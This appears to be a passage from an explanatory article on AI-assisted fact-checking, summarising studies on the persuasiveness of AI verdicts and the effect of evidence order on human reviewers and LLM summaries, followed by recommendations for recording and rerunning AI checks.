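Labelling a fact-check as AI-assisted doesn't necessarily make readers more careful. In three experiments with 3,978 people, fact-checks remained persuasive when readers knew that AI was involved (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*). Renault and colleagues report that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. However, reactions to Grok divided along party lines when participants knew it was Grok, while reactions to Perplexity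 did not.

Persuasive verdicts help when they are right, but DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that AI fact-checks can also make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. However, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees little evidence that using AI for political information will cause a widespread decline in political knowledge, although it still advises people to check other sources.

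### Order also affects the person checking

A person who reviews the evidence also has to read it in some order. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) looked for the order that lets people reach a verdict soonest. Their example is the claim that *Telos* was an album by a band formed in New York City. To reject this claim, a reader must learn from one sentence that the band was Forevermore and from another that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. Both sentences should therefore come early, and sentences that repeat the same facts can come later.

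They scored each ranking by how much unnecessary reading it caused:

score = 1 / (sentences read before the evidence is sufficient − fewest sentences needed + 1)

If the two necessary sentences are first and third, the score is 1 / (3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5. GPT-4o averaged 0.69 when it ranked all the sentences at once and 0.75 when it picked them one at a time, taking into account what it had already picked. The second method scored 0.94 on claims that needed one sentence but 0.51 on those that needed three or more.

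Five computer science students then checked 100 claims. They read ranked evidence one sentence at a time and stopped when they felt ready to decide. With selected evidence, they saw only the set of sentences that GPT-4o had chosen.

| Result | Ranked evidence | Selected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

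This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because only the ranked version let people continue reading. Nearly all of the 20-point gap comes from undecided cases, so the fixed sets may have lacked a necessary sentence. A test of order alone would give people the same sentences in different orders. The sample was also very small, with five students from one university.

The students stopped reading after about two and a half sentences, although the average claim had between 13 and 42 available, depending on the dataset. What they read therefore depended heavily on which sentences GPT-4o had put at the top. This worked well for these claims, but Alt and colleagues leave conflicting evidence to future work. If the first two sentences support a rumour and the fifth denies it, a reader who stops when satisfied will miss the denial.

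Adding a human reviewer won't necessarily correct an order effect. If the reviewer reads the same passages in the same order as the model, the first passage may influence both.

Many people will read only an AI summary of the evidence, and the order of the evidence can influence that summary too. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Ma tried all six orders and prompted the model to write a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly.

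The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a measure with a maximum of 1. Article order had no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and factual consistency. The bias toward the first article is small, but someone who reads only one summary can't detect it.

### What to ask for

Current disclosure practices cover only part of the problem. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession, commit to being open about their sources and methods and to correcting mistakes. The platform X labels notes written by AI, but readers can't learn from the label what evidence the model received or how stable its answer was.

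The recommendations below are inferences from the experiments, not findings of these studies or rules of the network. They are mainly for newsrooms and platforms, which can negotiate with a supplier or build their own system.

People who check claims with AI should ask for the passages exactly as the model received them, in the same order, with publishers, dates and web addresses. Links alone aren't enough, because pages change and the system may have cut part of the text. This request is realistic, since *ClaimCheck*, for example, lets users inspect each step of its work.

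They should also keep the complete prompt, the exact model version, settings such as temperature and thresholds, and the time of the search. The model's own explanation can't replace this record. In Naphade's experiment, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified the most influential passage only about a quarter of the time.

Before publishing a verdict, people who check claims with AI should rerun the system with the evidence in other orders, trying each order at least twice. Agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that a verdict is stable. If 90 per cent of orders lead to one verdict and the rest to another, five runs in random orders will all agree 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). With an 80–20 split, they will all agree 33 per cent of the time. The extra runs cost money, so they are best saved for verdicts that someone intends to publish or act on.

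Finally, fact-checkers who use AI should have a clear way to send a claim to a human reviewer, for example when the verdict changes, sources contradict one another, or the claim is so new that few reliable reports exist. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* proposes a similar system for platforms, in which AI sorts the claims, volunteers handle the simpler ones, and professionals investigate those that are complex or could do serious harm. The reviewer should read the strongest passages on both sides before looking at the AI's verdict, preferably in a different order from the one the model received. This seems sensible given how early the students stopped reading, but it needs testing.

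A record for the Pogba claim might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search | 26 October 2020, with the time and the queries |
| Evidence packet | 1. Mehr, 2. The Sun, 3. BBC, each with its full text, date and address |
| Prompt and model | Complete prompt, exact version and settings |
| Original order, two runs | Supported, supported |
| Reverse order, two runs | Refuted, not enough information |
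| Decision | Hold the verdict and ask the French federation for a statement |

Someone using a public chatbot can't get most of this. They can ask for links, open them, check the dates and look for a statement from the person concerned. It also helps to ask the question again in a new conversation. A different answer is a reason to doubt both, but the same answer may only mean that the chatbot found the same pages and read them in the same order.
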